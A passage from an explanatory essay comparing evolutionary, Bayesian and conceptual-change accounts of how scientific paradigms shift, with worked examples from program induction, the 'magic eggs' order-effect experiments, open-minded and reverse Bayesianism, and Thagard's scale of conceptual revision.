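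*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) turned the image into a model of how people learn what causes what. Three components can form 25 causal networks without loops, four can form 543, and five can form 29,281. Nobody can keep track of probabilities for all of these, so the researchers proposed that a learner remembers a single network and adds, removes or reverses individual connections as evidence comes in. Across three experiments, this model fitted people's judgements best overall. But individuals differed considerably, and a much simpler rule of thumb, drawing an arrow from whatever one has just switched on to whatever lights up, also did well.

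The ship is a good image of why people revise their beliefs locally, but it doesn't show whether sailors can turn any ship into any other without sinking on the way. That depends on what the intermediate ships are like.

### Rules as trees

Bramley and colleagues make the boldest recent claim for the evolutionary view, that innovation is *necessarily* incremental when people revise their overall model of the world. Their main argument is that a large random change is more likely to ruin a working system the more complex the system is, and a person's whole system of beliefs is extremely complex. They support this argument with methods from program induction, a branch of computer science in which a machine searches for a program that fits some examples.

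One can draw the correct rule for the magic eggs, segments times stripes minus spots, as a tree with five nodes. The minus sign is at the top, with one branch to "spots" and another to a multiplication sign, which branches to "segments" and "stripes".

A grammar, in this setting, is a recipe for growing such trees at random. Take a simplified grammar in which every blank has six equally likely fillings: segments, stripes, spots, or the sum, difference or product of two new blanks. The correct rule requires five particular choices, so its probability is

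$$\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{7{,}776}.$$

The grammar that Bramley and colleagues use has more branches, so the probability is lower, at 1 in 31,104. A learner who generated complete rules at random from that grammar would need about 21,600 attempts for an even chance of finding the right one. Rules that need fewer choices are more probable, so the grammar also provides the preference for simplicity that modellers build into their priors.

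Suppose the learner already has a rule with one wrong symbol, a plus sign at the top where there should be a minus. A common method called tree regrowth picks a node at random, deletes it along with everything below it, and fills the gap from the grammar. Since the mistake is at the top, correcting it means deleting the entire rule and growing a new one. In the simplified grammar, the chance of getting the correct tree in one step is $\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{7{,}776}$, or 1 in 38,880, compared with 1 in 7,776 when starting with nothing.

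Another method, tree surgery, changes one node and leaves the rest of the tree alone. If it picks one of the five nodes at random and swaps it for one of the two other symbols of the same kind, the chance of the right edit is $\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{2}$, or 1 in 10. The version that researchers have compared with human guesses can also add, remove or insert nodes, so its chance would be somewhat lower, but still far higher than regrowth's. Both methods make local changes in some sense, but the chance of making the right edit depends heavily on which changes count as small.

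### Accepting and storing changes

For keeping changes, Bramley and colleagues use the Metropolis rule, which physicists devised in 1953 for simulating matter. If $h$ is the current hypothesis, $h'$ the altered one and $d$ the data, and if each is as likely to be proposed from the other, the probability of accepting the change is

$$a = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}\right).$$

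The learner always accepts an improvement. If a change makes the hypothesis one-fifth as probable, the learner accepts it one time in five, which allows the search to leave a local optimum. If the search can reach every hypothesis, it will in the long run spend time on each in proportion to its posterior probability.

The rule works well only if a partly correct hypothesis gets partial credit. Suppose each egg rule gives a probability of 0.9 to the length it predicts and 0.01 to each of ten other lengths. The rule with the plus sign is right about the three eggs that have no spots and wrong about the three that do. The rule with the minus sign is right about all six, which makes the data $(0.9/0.01)^3 = 729{,}000$ times as probable. The search will accept the new sign at once and almost never change it back. But if a single wrong prediction reduced a rule's score to zero, the rule with the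 plus sign would score no better than a rule that was wrong about every egg, and scores could not guide the search through partly correct rules to better ones.

Programs often create this kind of difficulty, because changing one symbol can change every result. *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (2022) describes a system that infers the sound and word-formation rules of languages. The paper says that the space of programs lacks the local smoothness that Metropolis-style searches exploit, so the system uses an exhaustive solver, which is guaranteed to find the best grammar eventually. Because the solver cannot handle the number of rules in a large body of data, the system starts from a small theory and extends it gradually. This supports building theories in stages, but not the idea that random edits are enough to find each stage.

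A Metropolis search also keeps only its current hypothesis. If it finds a useful combination and then loses it to another change, it has to find the combination again. Bramley and colleagues therefore add an adaptor grammar, which stores finished pieces in a library and can reuse each one as if it were a basic symbol. They compare this to a programmer who often needs an average, writes a function called "mean" once, and calls it by name afterward.

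In Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022), in *Powering up causal generalization*, the chance of reusing a stored piece depends on how often the learner has stored it. If a library holds $n$ entries of the required type, counting repeats, and $m$ of them are copies of one piece, the equations give that piece a probability of

$$\frac{m - d}{\alpha + n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $d$ are settings that control how readily the learner builds something new. With $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, a piece that accounts for 6 of 10 entries has a probability of $5.8/11$, or about 53 per cent. The piece's own complexity does not appear in the formula.

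If "segments times stripes" is added to the simplified grammar as a seventh equally likely filling, the correct rule takes three choices instead of five, and its probability rises from 1 in 7,776 to 1 in 343. The learner still makes small changes, but each one can now add more of the rule at once. Bramley and colleagues use this to explain how complex ideas grow in a mind whose capacity for search stays about the same. They add that a learner can store the wrong pieces, which makes the right idea harder to find.

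Storing pieces in a library also makes a learner's beliefs depend on the order of the evidence, because the first cases determine which pieces are available for later ones. Experimenters can test for this effect, which is absent from ordinary Bayesian inference when the learner has a fixed prior and calculates everything exactly, since multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product.

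### Experiments on people

*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023) reports four online experiments with 570 adults. Participants watched three eggs change three sticks, wrote down their best guess at the rule, and predicted what would happen in eight new cases. They then saw three more eggs and repeated both tasks, with the earlier examples still on the screen. Each prediction was a number from 0 to 16, so a random guess had about a 6 per cent chance of matching the intended rule.

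One group saw the eggs without spots first, so they could work out that stripes multiply the length before dealing with spots. Another group saw the same six examples in the opposite order, starting with eggs that had both stripes and spots. The first two experiments differed only in swapping the roles of stripes and spots, and their pooled results were as follows.

| | Simple eggs first | Complicated eggs first |
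|---|---|---|
| Predictions matching the rule, after all six examples | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| People who stated the rule at the end | 37.8% | 6% |
| People who gave a complicated rule after three examples | 31.7% | 89% |

This is a large effect for a difference in order alone. Bramley and colleagues describe it more starkly, writing that almost half of one group found the rule and nobody in the other did. "Nobody" is accurate only for the first experiment, where the gap in predictions was smaller, at 46.9 against 33.0 per cent. In the helpful order, 79 per cent of the people who realised early that one feature multiplies went on to find the full rule. In the unhelpful order, half of those who had started with a complicated rule kept it or made it more elaborate after seeing the simple examples, much as chemists kept adjusting the phlogiston theory.

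The other two experiments gave the theory less support. The researchers first taught some participants that spots subtract, and then that stripes multiply. Someone who stores "segments minus spots" and reuses it should conclude that the new length is the stripes times that whole difference. Only five of the 126 people in this group wrote that rule, while about eleven wrote the original rule, which multiplies first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people prefer to add or subtract separate effects, and that this habit can override the order in which they saw the evidence.

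Their adaptor grammar predicted people's answers better than a model that searches a fixed grammar without storing anything, and far better than several kinds of regression. The most successful version combined predictions from reading the examples forwards and backwards, because participants could scroll up and look again. However, the model could not express "if" rules, which many participants wrote. The program in the 2022 report also went through templates of increasing depth and checked the rules that fitted them, rather than making random edits to a current rule. The order effect is therefore good evidence that people reuse earlier ideas, but it gives little evidence about whether they search by blind mutation.

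*Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference* (Fränken, Theodoropoulos and Bramley, 2022) bears more directly on the size of people's steps. Participants ran small experiments in a simulated environment to find a hidden rule, made a guess, saw more evidence, and revised the guess. Their revisions kept peculiar features of their first guesses. Fränken and colleagues report that people often changed something near the top of a rule and left the parts below it alone, which surgery can do and regrowth cannot. Surgery predicted the revisions better than regrowth did. A very local search also predicted them better than either an ideal Bayesian reasoner or a learner who keeps a guess until it fails and then draws a new one.

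Anchoring of this kind can also affect which evidence people look for. Bramley and colleagues point to an experiment in which Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Many suspected that the numbers had to rise by two, tried other sequences that did, and were told each time that the sequence fit the rule. The rule was that the numbers had to be in ascending order. People can design tests only to distinguish between hypotheses they have already thought of.

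These experiments used very small problems. The egg task took about ten minutes. Every adult who took part already knew how to multiply and subtract, and the display made it obvious that they should count spots, stripes and segments. Nobody had to decide what counted as a good explanation or had built a career or laboratory around the first guess. Bramley and colleagues expect people to be even more anchored when they revise a whole view of the world, because a random alternative to something so large would almost certainly fail. That prediction is reasonable, but none of these experiments measured it.

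The results also explain why a framework persists better than they explain how it is replaced. By the end everyone had seen the same six examples, but most of those who started badly were still stuck. The few who recovered may have done so by reviewing the examples in a different order, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the group's modest improvement. Historians often find that revolutions involve rereading old evidence from a new starting point, but this is not a small edit to the current rule.

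### Are scientists' variations blind?

The egg problem also shows how hard it is to keep people's edits blind. A rule with a plus sign where there should be a minus predicts a stick that is too long by twice the number of spots, and it is correct whenever there are no spots. Anyone who notices this will change the sign straight away, whereas random surgery is just as likely to replace "segments" or "stripes". The person's edit is not blind by Campbell's definition, because it uses the direction of the error, but it is still about as small as an edit can be.

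Bramley and colleagues reply that they use "random" in a subjective sense, to mean that the process that uses a variation cannot predict it. They agree that an expert watchmaker is more likely than an amateur to improve on the best existing watch. Expertise lets the watchmaker search near promising designs, perseverance allows many attempts, and the rest is luck. Expertise is also the stored result of earlier searches, and they think foresight stops at exactly the point where a real conceptual innovation begins.

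The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in 1980 that scientists form hypotheses to solve particular problems, so their variations are unlike mutations. Maria Kronfeldner, also a philosopher, reviewed the defences of the analogy in 2010 and found that its supporters no longer denied that hypothesis formation is guided, but argued that an important similarity remains. She concluded that these arguments either made the Darwinian claim trivial, confused different meanings of blindness, or lacked evidence. The charge of triviality applies to Campbell's answer about eyesight, because if guidance counts as blind whenever it came from earlier blind trials, it is hard to imagine a discovery that would count against the theory.

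The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has tried to rescue the idea by defining it more carefully. The dispute does not divide neatly by discipline, since philosophers and psychologists are on both sides of it, as his lecture slides *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) point out. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the two camps had failed to agree for half a century because neither had properly defined creativity or blindness. He describes an idea by its initial probability $p$ of occurring to someone, its eventual usefulness $u$, and the person's prior knowledge $v$ of that usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An idea's "sightedness" and creativity are then

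$$s = p\,u\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v).$$

A routine solution with $p = 0.9$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.9$ has a sightedness of 0.81 and a creativity of 0.01. A surprising success with $p = 0.1$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$ has a sightedness of 0.01 and a creativity of 0.81. These measures make blindness a matter of degree, which is an improvement. But the inverse relation between creativity and sightedness follows from the definitions, so it cannot show how scientists arrive at new ideas. An idea could also be improbable and of unknown value yet result from careful reasoning.

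Niels Bohr's model of the atom is a useful historical test of this view. Kuhn and the historian John Heilbron reconstructed how Bohr arrived at the model, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their account. In mid-1912 Bohr had little interest in atomic models, but within six weeks he was applying a quantum condition to Ernest Rutherford's atom. Specific problems guided his reading and research. He then read papers by J. W. Nicholson, whose atomic model used Planck's constant. Nicholson's model was wrong, but it sent Bohr in the right direction. In February 1913 a conversation with his colleague H. M. Hansen, a spectroscopist, supplied the last piece, a known formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and Bohr finished the work within the year.

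Luck played a part, since Bohr could not have known that Nicholson's faulty model or a chance conversation would help. But he knew what he was looking for, and he recognised the formula's importance because of the problem he was working on. The history looks like a chain of fairly small steps, most of them guided, so it supports the evolutionary view's claim that change is incremental much more than its claim that change is blind.

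Evolutionary change can be incremental without being blind. AI systems that evolve programs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), work this way because they get their variants from a language model trained on existing code. For paradigm shifts, what matters is whether the change is incremental, and the weakness of this idea is that what counts as a small change depends on what is already stored. Bramley and colleagues count analogy, to a first approximation, as the reuse of a stored piece. When Joseph Priestley suggested in 1767 that electrical attraction follows the same inverse-square law as gravity, he carried over a whole mathematical structure at once. The theory counts this as a single edit because the law was already in his library of stored pieces. De Benedetto and Poth (2024), in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, similarly describe new concepts as the outcome of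 repeatedly combining representations from different domains, an idea they take from studies of conceptual change in science.

If any combination of stored pieces counts as a small step, then nearly every discovery is incremental, and the claim that innovation *must* be incremental rules out very little. The claim becomes informative only if the modeller specifies in advance what is in the library and which edits are allowed. The egg experiments meet that condition, because Zhao and colleagues wrote down the basic symbols before comparing the model with people. Nobody has written such a list for the chemists of 1770, so the claim that small edits could have taken them from phlogiston to oxygen is so far only an analogy.

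## The Bayesian view: a paradigm as a high-level hypothesis

Bayesians can ask how strongly the evidence supported the phlogiston and oxygen theories once chemists had stated both, without explaining how chemists got from one to the other. This approach separates discovering a theory from justifying it, a distinction Kuhn rejected. Wesley Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, recalled being so shocked by the rejection that he put *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* down unfinished. He later went back to it and came to think that Bayes' rule could account for much of what Kuhn had said about choosing between theories. If so, scientists can replace a paradigm using the same reasoning they use to revise details within it.

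### Plausibility judgements as priors

For the sake of argument, Kuhn supposed that each scientist uses "some Bayesian algorithm" to work out how probable a theory is. He asked whether all rational scientists would use the same algorithm or different ones that gave different results. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), Salmon suggested that they might instead all use Bayes' rule but put different numbers into it.

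Many of the differences are in the priors, which Salmon identified with scientists' judgements of plausibility. For example, an inverse-square law of gravity seemed plausible before anyone tested it, because a force that spreads evenly from a particle has to cover a sphere whose surface grows with the square of the distance. A theory that contradicts well-established laws starts with a low prior, as does a needlessly complicated one in many fields. Salmon therefore thought that consistency and simplicity, two of Kuhn's five values, influence the choice of theory through the priors. He wanted a prior to be a scientist's best estimate of how often hypotheses of that kind have succeeded, which would make it a judgement about facts. This is a good answer to the charge that priors are only a matter of taste, but it is hard to say what kind of hypothesis a radically new theory is.

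Bayes' rule also needs the overall probability of the evidence, and that depends partly on the catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the theories so far stated is true. Salmon thought nobody could estimate how probable the catch-all makes a piece of evidence, because that would mean guessing the future history of science. His solution was to compare two theories with each other, as with the egg rules, so that the catch-all drops out. For theories $T_1$ and $T_2$ and evidence $E$,

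$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid E)}{P(T_1 \mid E)} = \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T_2)}{P(E \mid T_1)}.$$

A scientist who preferred $T_1$ should switch to $T_2$ when the evidence favours $T_2$ by a larger factor than the priors favoured $T_1$. This fits well with Kuhn's view that scientists do not abandon a theory until they have another to replace it.

But a ratio cannot show that both theories are bad. In 1831, when the wave theory of light was displacing the particle theory, the physicist David Brewster reported on the state of optics. He had found that some gases block light of one precise colour but let through light of almost the same colour, which neither theory could explain. He conceded that the wave theory had no equal in explaining and predicting other phenomena, yet he thought it was false. The dark lines this blocking leaves in the spectrum turned out to depend on the structure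 of atoms, and decades later they helped to overthrow classical physics. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong in 1831, though his own formula leaves it out.

He also admitted that he had not dealt with incommensurability and had assumed that both sides share their background knowledge. This is a large assumption, because evidence overwhelms different priors only if people agree on the likelihoods. Chemists who disagreed about whether weight measures the quantity of matter would not have agreed on how probable a heavier calx was under each theory.

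### Frameworks that generate theories

Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, put theories on different levels, whereas Salmon compared them one pair at a time and treated them all as the same sort of thing. In their hierarchical Bayesian model, a high-level theory specifies how to build more specific theories and makes some of them more probable than others. The model represents part of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm, the general principles that determine which specific hypotheses are worth considering. In this model, normal science is learning which specific theory is right given a high-level theory, and a paradigm shift is a change in the probabilities of the high-level theories.

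Only the specific theories make predictions, so evidence reaches a framework through them. If framework $F$ gives each specific theory $h$ the probability $P(h \mid F)$, the likelihood of the framework is the average

$$P(D \mid F) = \sum_h P(D \mid h)\,P(h \mid F).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that framework A generates four equally probable theories. One gives the data a probability of 0.8 and the others give them practically none, so the likelihood of A is 0.8/4, or 0.2. Framework B generates forty equally probable theories, two of which predict the data with certainty, so its likelihood is 2/40, or 0.05. The data support A four times as strongly, even though the best theories in B fit better than any in A, because B could have accommodated so many other results. By the same reasoning, the phlogiston theory gained little support when one of its many versions fitted the weight of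 a calx.

Henderson and colleagues' most detailed example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. At the bottom level are particular curves. Above them are families such as straight lines, quadratics and cubics, and at the top is a choice between two frameworks, one that builds curves from powers of $x$ and one that builds them from sine waves. The researchers gave the frameworks equal priors and generated noisy data from a cubic. With only a few points, the sine-wave framework was more probable, but the correct framework overtook it as points accumulated. This happened because the averaging favoured the framework that needed less complexity to fit the data. Fit alone could not have decided between them, since either framework can approximate any ordinary curve as closely as one likes.

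A technical objection to this view is that nobody could rationally prefer lines to quadratics, because every straight line is also a quadratic whose squared term is zero, and a special case can never be more probable than the general case that contains it. Henderson and colleagues answer that the model compares recipes, which are rivals even when they can produce the same curve. Suppose the recipe for lines has probability 0.6, and the recipe for quadratics has probability 0.4 and produces a straight line one time in ten. The probability that the curve is straight is then $0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64$, and the probability that it is either straight or quadratic is 1, as logic requires. The recipe for lines is still the more probable one. Kuhn likewise insisted that a new paradigm is an alternative to the old one, even where their predictions agree.

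A medical example shows how a framework guides research. Suppose a framework allows behaviours to cause diseases and diseases to cause symptoms, but no other links. Doctors then notice that people who work in a certain factory often have chest pain. The simplest change to their theory would be to add a direct link from factory work to chest pain, but the framework does not allow it. Explaining the pain through a known disease may predict other symptoms that the workers do not have. In that case, the most probable theory will eventually include a disease that nobody had listed at the start.

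A learner can also infer the framework itself from the data, and can do so before working out the details. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulation by Vikash Mansinghka and others in which a program had to learn the causal links among 16 variables. After 20 examples, it had concluded that diseases cause symptoms, not the reverse, but could not yet identify any particular link. After a few more examples, it identified the particular links almost perfectly. A program without the upper level kept inferring links that ran from symptoms to diseases.

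Kuhn thought that scientists change paradigms by a different process from the one they use within a paradigm. Henderson and colleagues disagree, and their slogan is "Many levels, one dynamical principle". On their view, the same rule updates every level, but the evidence for a framework is always indirect, so a judgement about frameworks can seem to depend on simplicity or convenience when it ultimately depends on data. The curve example gives this view limited support, because its designers chose both frameworks in advance and both describe the same points on the same graph. The language changes from powers of $x$ to sine waves, but the data and the measure of success stay fixed, and Kuhn thought these could change too.

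### How steady updating produces a sudden change of mind

If the same rule operates throughout, it may seem strange that scientists so often describe a revolution as a conversion. A calculation with invented numbers shows why there is no conflict. Let the old framework have a prior of 0.99 and the new one 0.01, and let each anomaly be three times as probable under the new framework as under the old. Each anomaly then divides the odds in favour of the old framework by three, so after $n$ anomalies its probability is

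$$\frac{99}{99 + 3^n}.$$

| Anomalies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the old framework | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Every anomaly carries the same weight, yet the first two lower the probability by only 0.07 and the next three lower it by 0.63. If asked which framework is right, this scientist would name the old one after each of the first four anomalies and the new one after the fifth. A colleague who started at 0.9999 would change sides only at the ninth. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, though for a while each may well find the other unreasonable. Kuhn's observation that scientists convert at different times therefore does not show that they use different methods.

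The calculation treats the anomalies as independent, which real ones may not be. If chemists already know that mercury and tin gain weight when roasted, learning that lead does too adds little evidence. The calculation also ignores the possibility of revising the old framework to fit the anomalies. Salmon calls such revisions "plausible scenarios", extra assumptions that make an awkward result probable. Copernicans, for example, explained why the stars do not appear to shift as the earth moves by assuming that they are immensely far away. Adding such an assumption raises the theory's likelihood but lowers its prior to the extent that the assumption is implausible.

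Suppose that some adjustment would make every anomaly as probable under the old framework as under the new. The evidence then cannot distinguish the new framework from the adjusted old one, so which is more probable depends on the priors. With the numbers above, the adjusted framework stays ahead if its supporters consider the adjustment more than about 1 per cent plausible, since $0.99 \times 1/99 = 0.01$. A chemist who gave a 5 per cent chance to the idea that phlogiston has negative weight could keep recording heavier calxes indefinitely without abandoning phlogiston. Whether that is stubborn or reasonable depends on whether 5 per cent was a sensible figure, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

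### Theories that nobody has stated

The most serious problem with the calculation is the prior of 0.01. Using it assumes that chemists could assign the new framework a probability before the first anomaly. No chemist in 1760 did so, because the oxygen theory did not yet exist. Setting the prior to zero does not help, since Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior and the result would stay at zero whatever the evidence. Nor could anyone have calculated a likelihood, because nobody can work out the predictions of a theory that has not been stated.

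The philosopher John Earman discussed this difficulty, the problem of new theories, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). When a new theory arrives, scientists have to spread their probabilities over a larger set of theories, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how. According to Henderson and colleagues, Earman gave up on a Bayesian solution and appealed, much as Kuhn had, to a community that reaches consensus through "persuasions rather than proof". They also report that another philosopher, Donald Gillies, considers Bayesian methods valid only where researchers can fix the set of theories in advance, and thinks that listing every theory they might ever need would waste their time.

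The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave reasons to think the problem is common. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their own day supported well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He was arguing against the belief that our best current theories are probably true, but his "unconceived alternatives" also count against any calculation that divides all the probability among the theories scientists have thought of.

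Henderson and colleagues reply that a hierarchical model does not need a list of hypotheses. The recipe for disease networks covers networks with diseases that nobody has named, and it gives each of these networks a small prior from the start. Ordinary updating on the evidence can then raise one of them to near certainty.

This solves part of the problem. Earman distinguished weak revolutions, in which the new theory was already among the possibilities but nobody had stated it, from strong ones, in which the space of possibilities itself changes. Henderson and colleagues claim to model only the weak kind. They add that strong revolutions may be rare, because historians who look closely at a supposed example usually find that earlier frameworks did much to guide it. That may be true, but their model requires more than guidance. It requires a set of rules, written before the revolution, that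 already generates the later theory, and nobody has produced one for the chemistry of 1770.

### Keeping some probability in reserve

Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, proposed in 1970 that scientists should reserve some probability for the catch-all. According to Salmon, Shimony reasoned that serious hypotheses from serious scientists sometimes succeed, so they deserve a probability above zero. But science is difficult, and the right theory has often been one nobody had yet thought of, so the stated theories should get fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one.

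When somebody states a new theory, its probability comes out of this reserve, a step that Earman called "shaving off". He was not satisfied with it, partly because later theories would start with less and less probability. Suppose the reserve is 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left. The first gets 0.1, the second 0.05, and the tenth about 0.0002. The tenth theory starts so low only because it was proposed after the others, which is no reason to think it less probable.

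In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) avoid this by never giving the reserve a number. They illustrate their "open-minded Bayesianism" with a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $0.2^5 = 0.00032$ for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally probable, she should now consider the careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one.

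But even in a careless kitchen, five positives out of five is a very surprising result. The inspector wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever the state of the food. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot take this hypothesis into account, because it was not in the original set. Open-minded Bayesianism separates it from the catch-all and gives it a prior retroactively. If the three hypotheses get equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen with working strips. The probability of a careless kitchen with working strips drops from nearly 1 to about 0.0003, although she has not tested another dish.

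This sudden change differs in kind from the one in the table, and in one respect it is closer to Kuhn's description. The inspector changes her mind because she has a new idea about evidence she already had. Such cases had long puzzled philosophers, because on the usual Bayesian view, evidence that someone has already taken into account cannot raise the probability of anything. Yet anomalies are often well known before anyone invents the theory that explains them. Wenmackers and Romeijn compare normal science to the periods when the inspector ignores the catch-all, and revolutions to the moments when she draws on it.

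The drawback of this approach is that it makes every probability conditional. The inspector can say how probable contamination is only if she assumes that one of her three hypotheses is true. The new hypothesis also has to concern the same possible observations as the old ones, and Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that changing the possible observations would be more radical. An example would be switching from recording how long a swinging stone takes to come to rest to recording how long each swing takes.

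Giving credit for old evidence is also risky, because somebody can always invent a hypothesis that fits past results perfectly, and then another when the next result refutes it. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, showed that the method therefore loses a guarantee that Bayesians value, which is that a learner whose set of hypotheses includes the true one will eventually make the same predictions as that hypothesis. They restore a version of the guarantee by removing the advantage a new hypothesis gains from fitting data already collected. Under that rule, the five positive tests would no longer count in favour of contaminated strips, and the inspector would have to test more dishes. The rule is a sensible precaution against fitting theories to the data afterwards, but it gives up the credit for old evidence that made the example resemble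 a revolution.

### Preserving the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reached a similar rule from the theory of rational choice. They point out that Bayesian learning only shrinks the set of possibilities, as evidence rules some out, whereas a discovery can enlarge it. Columbus could plan for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) defines a possibility as a full statement of what each available action would lead to. Two actions with two possible outcomes give four possibilities, and discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine.

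Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery leaves people's preferences unchanged wherever the new possibilities make no difference. From this and the standard axioms of rational choice, they prove that the old possibilities keep the same relative probabilities. In the earlier example, the old framework had a probability of 0.79 and its rival 0.21 after three anomalies. If a third framework is added with a probability of 0.4, the others fall to 0.47 and 0.13, and the old one is still about 3.7 times as probable as its rival.

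Reverse Bayesianism also applies to results that people had considered impossible, because it lets a probability rise from zero. In Newton's mechanics, for example, light from a moving torch should travel faster than light from a stationary one. A convinced Newtonian would have assigned zero probability to the two speeds being equal, and so could not have learned by Bayes' rule that they are.

The rule does not determine how far the probability rises. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine people's priors either. That is a fair defence of the rule as a standard of rational belief, but it is less helpful for explaining a revolution. The rule allows the third framework to enter with a probability of 0.01 or 0.9, and which framework scientists adopt depends on that number.

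Critics have also attacked the rule's requirement that people keep the old ratios. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson use counterexamples to argue that rationality does not always require this. Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction on the rule would repair it.

The food inspector's case shows what can go wrong. Before she considered that the strips might be contaminated, "the kitchen is careful" and "the kitchen is careful and the strips work" meant the same to her, and both were 3.2 million times less probable than their careless counterparts. Now they differ, because the ratio should stay the same only if the strips work. If they are contaminated, which is now almost certain, the tests provide no evidence about the kitchen, and she should consider it about as likely to be careful as careless. The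 ratio cannot stay the same for both statements, so she has to decide which one matches her earlier belief.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes that people first have to revise their picture of what is possible, and that only then can a rule such as reverse Bayesianism extend their beliefs to the new picture. This relates to Kuhn's argument about kinds. An astronomer who wants to carry over the old probabilities for statements about planets has to decide whether those statements are still about the same things once the sun no longer counts as a planet and the earth does.

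Other proposals loosen the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out old possibilities as well as add new ones, as one would expect when a new theory contradicts an old one. Schipper (2025) thinks reverse Bayesianism relies too heavily on the old probabilities. In Schipper's version, people have several candidate sets of priors, with more confidence in some than in others, and a new idea can lead them to switch from one set to another. Karni and Vierø (2016) describe people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine and who take that expectation into account when they choose. This comes closest to Shimony's advice, although expecting a discovery does not give people the new idea itself.

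All these rules apply only after someone has thought of the new possibility. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that their model doesn't cover the decision to introduce a theory, though they suggest that poor predictions could prompt it. The inspector's results prompt her to introduce one, because they were improbable on every hypothesis she had. But the results would fit a poisoner in the kitchen or a bad delivery of chicken about as well as contaminated strips, and none of the three appears in her calculation.

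## The view that new concepts need their own kind of learning

The food inspector who thought of contaminated test strips already knew what strips and contamination were, so her new hypothesis needed no new concepts. Several philosophers and psychologists think scientific revolutions are different, because the people who make them must first build the concepts the new theory uses. They distinguish belief revision, which changes what someone believes, from conceptual change, which changes the concepts used to state those beliefs. They also think psychologists and historians can find out how conceptual change works, whereas Kuhn compared it to a sudden switch in perception.

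Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, accepts that learning in general is a kind of hypothesis testing, but argues that at the start of a conceptual change the learner cannot state the hypotheses to be tested. Bayes' rule then cannot be applied, and a search has no symbols from which to build the right answer.

### Thagard's scale

In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), Thagard proposed a theory of conceptual change meant to cover every major scientific revolution, from Copernicus to plate tectonics. He treated a system of concepts as a network with four main kinds of link: kind (a canary is a kind of bird), part (a beak is part of a bird), rule (canaries are typically yellow), and instance (Tweety is a canary). The kind and part links form hierarchies that together describe what the world contains.

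*Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) lists the possible changes to such a network from the mildest to the most radical.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding an instance | That blob in the distance is a whale |
| Adding a rule | Whales eat sardines |
| Adding a part | Whales have spleens |
| Adding a link between kinds | A dolphin is a kind of whale |
| Adding a concept | Sound wave |
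| Collapsing a distinction | Darwin gave up the sharp line between species and varieties |
| Moving a concept to another branch | Darwin moved humans in among the animals |
| Changing the principle of classification | Darwin classified by descent instead of by form |

Thagard counted nine degrees, because he divided rules into weak and strong ones. He claimed that logicians' theories of belief revision, which describe how someone adds a sentence to a consistent set or removes one, could handle only the first two rows. Learning that whales eat sardines leaves one's other beliefs unchanged, but reclassifying whales from fish to mammals also changes what one expects of their breathing, blood and young. Thagard (1990) had already illustrated the degrees with the history of the concept of acid.

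He accepted that logic can express whatever his networks can, including the new system. He saw the difference in how people get from one system to another. His challenge to an incremental model is therefore more about how people reach a new theory than about how they state it.

Bozdag and De Benedetto answered the challenge with a formal model that revises networks instead of sentences. Suppose a network classifies whales as fish, and both fish and mammals as animals. Adding a link from whales to mammals gives whales two separate routes to the top of the hierarchy, which the model forbids for much the same reason that Kuhn's no-overlap principle does. The procedure adds the new link and whatever follows from it, then keeps a consistent part of the result. If the new link takes priority, the link from whales to fish is removed.

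The model can reproduce eight of Thagard's nine degrees in this way, so most of his radical changes are ordinary operations once the units are concepts, though somebody has to supply the new links. The model leaves out the degree in the last row of the table, which is the closest to Kuhn's claim that revolutions change standards. When Darwin changed the principle of classification, most animals kept their places, so a diagram of the links might hardly have changed even though the reason for drawing them was different.

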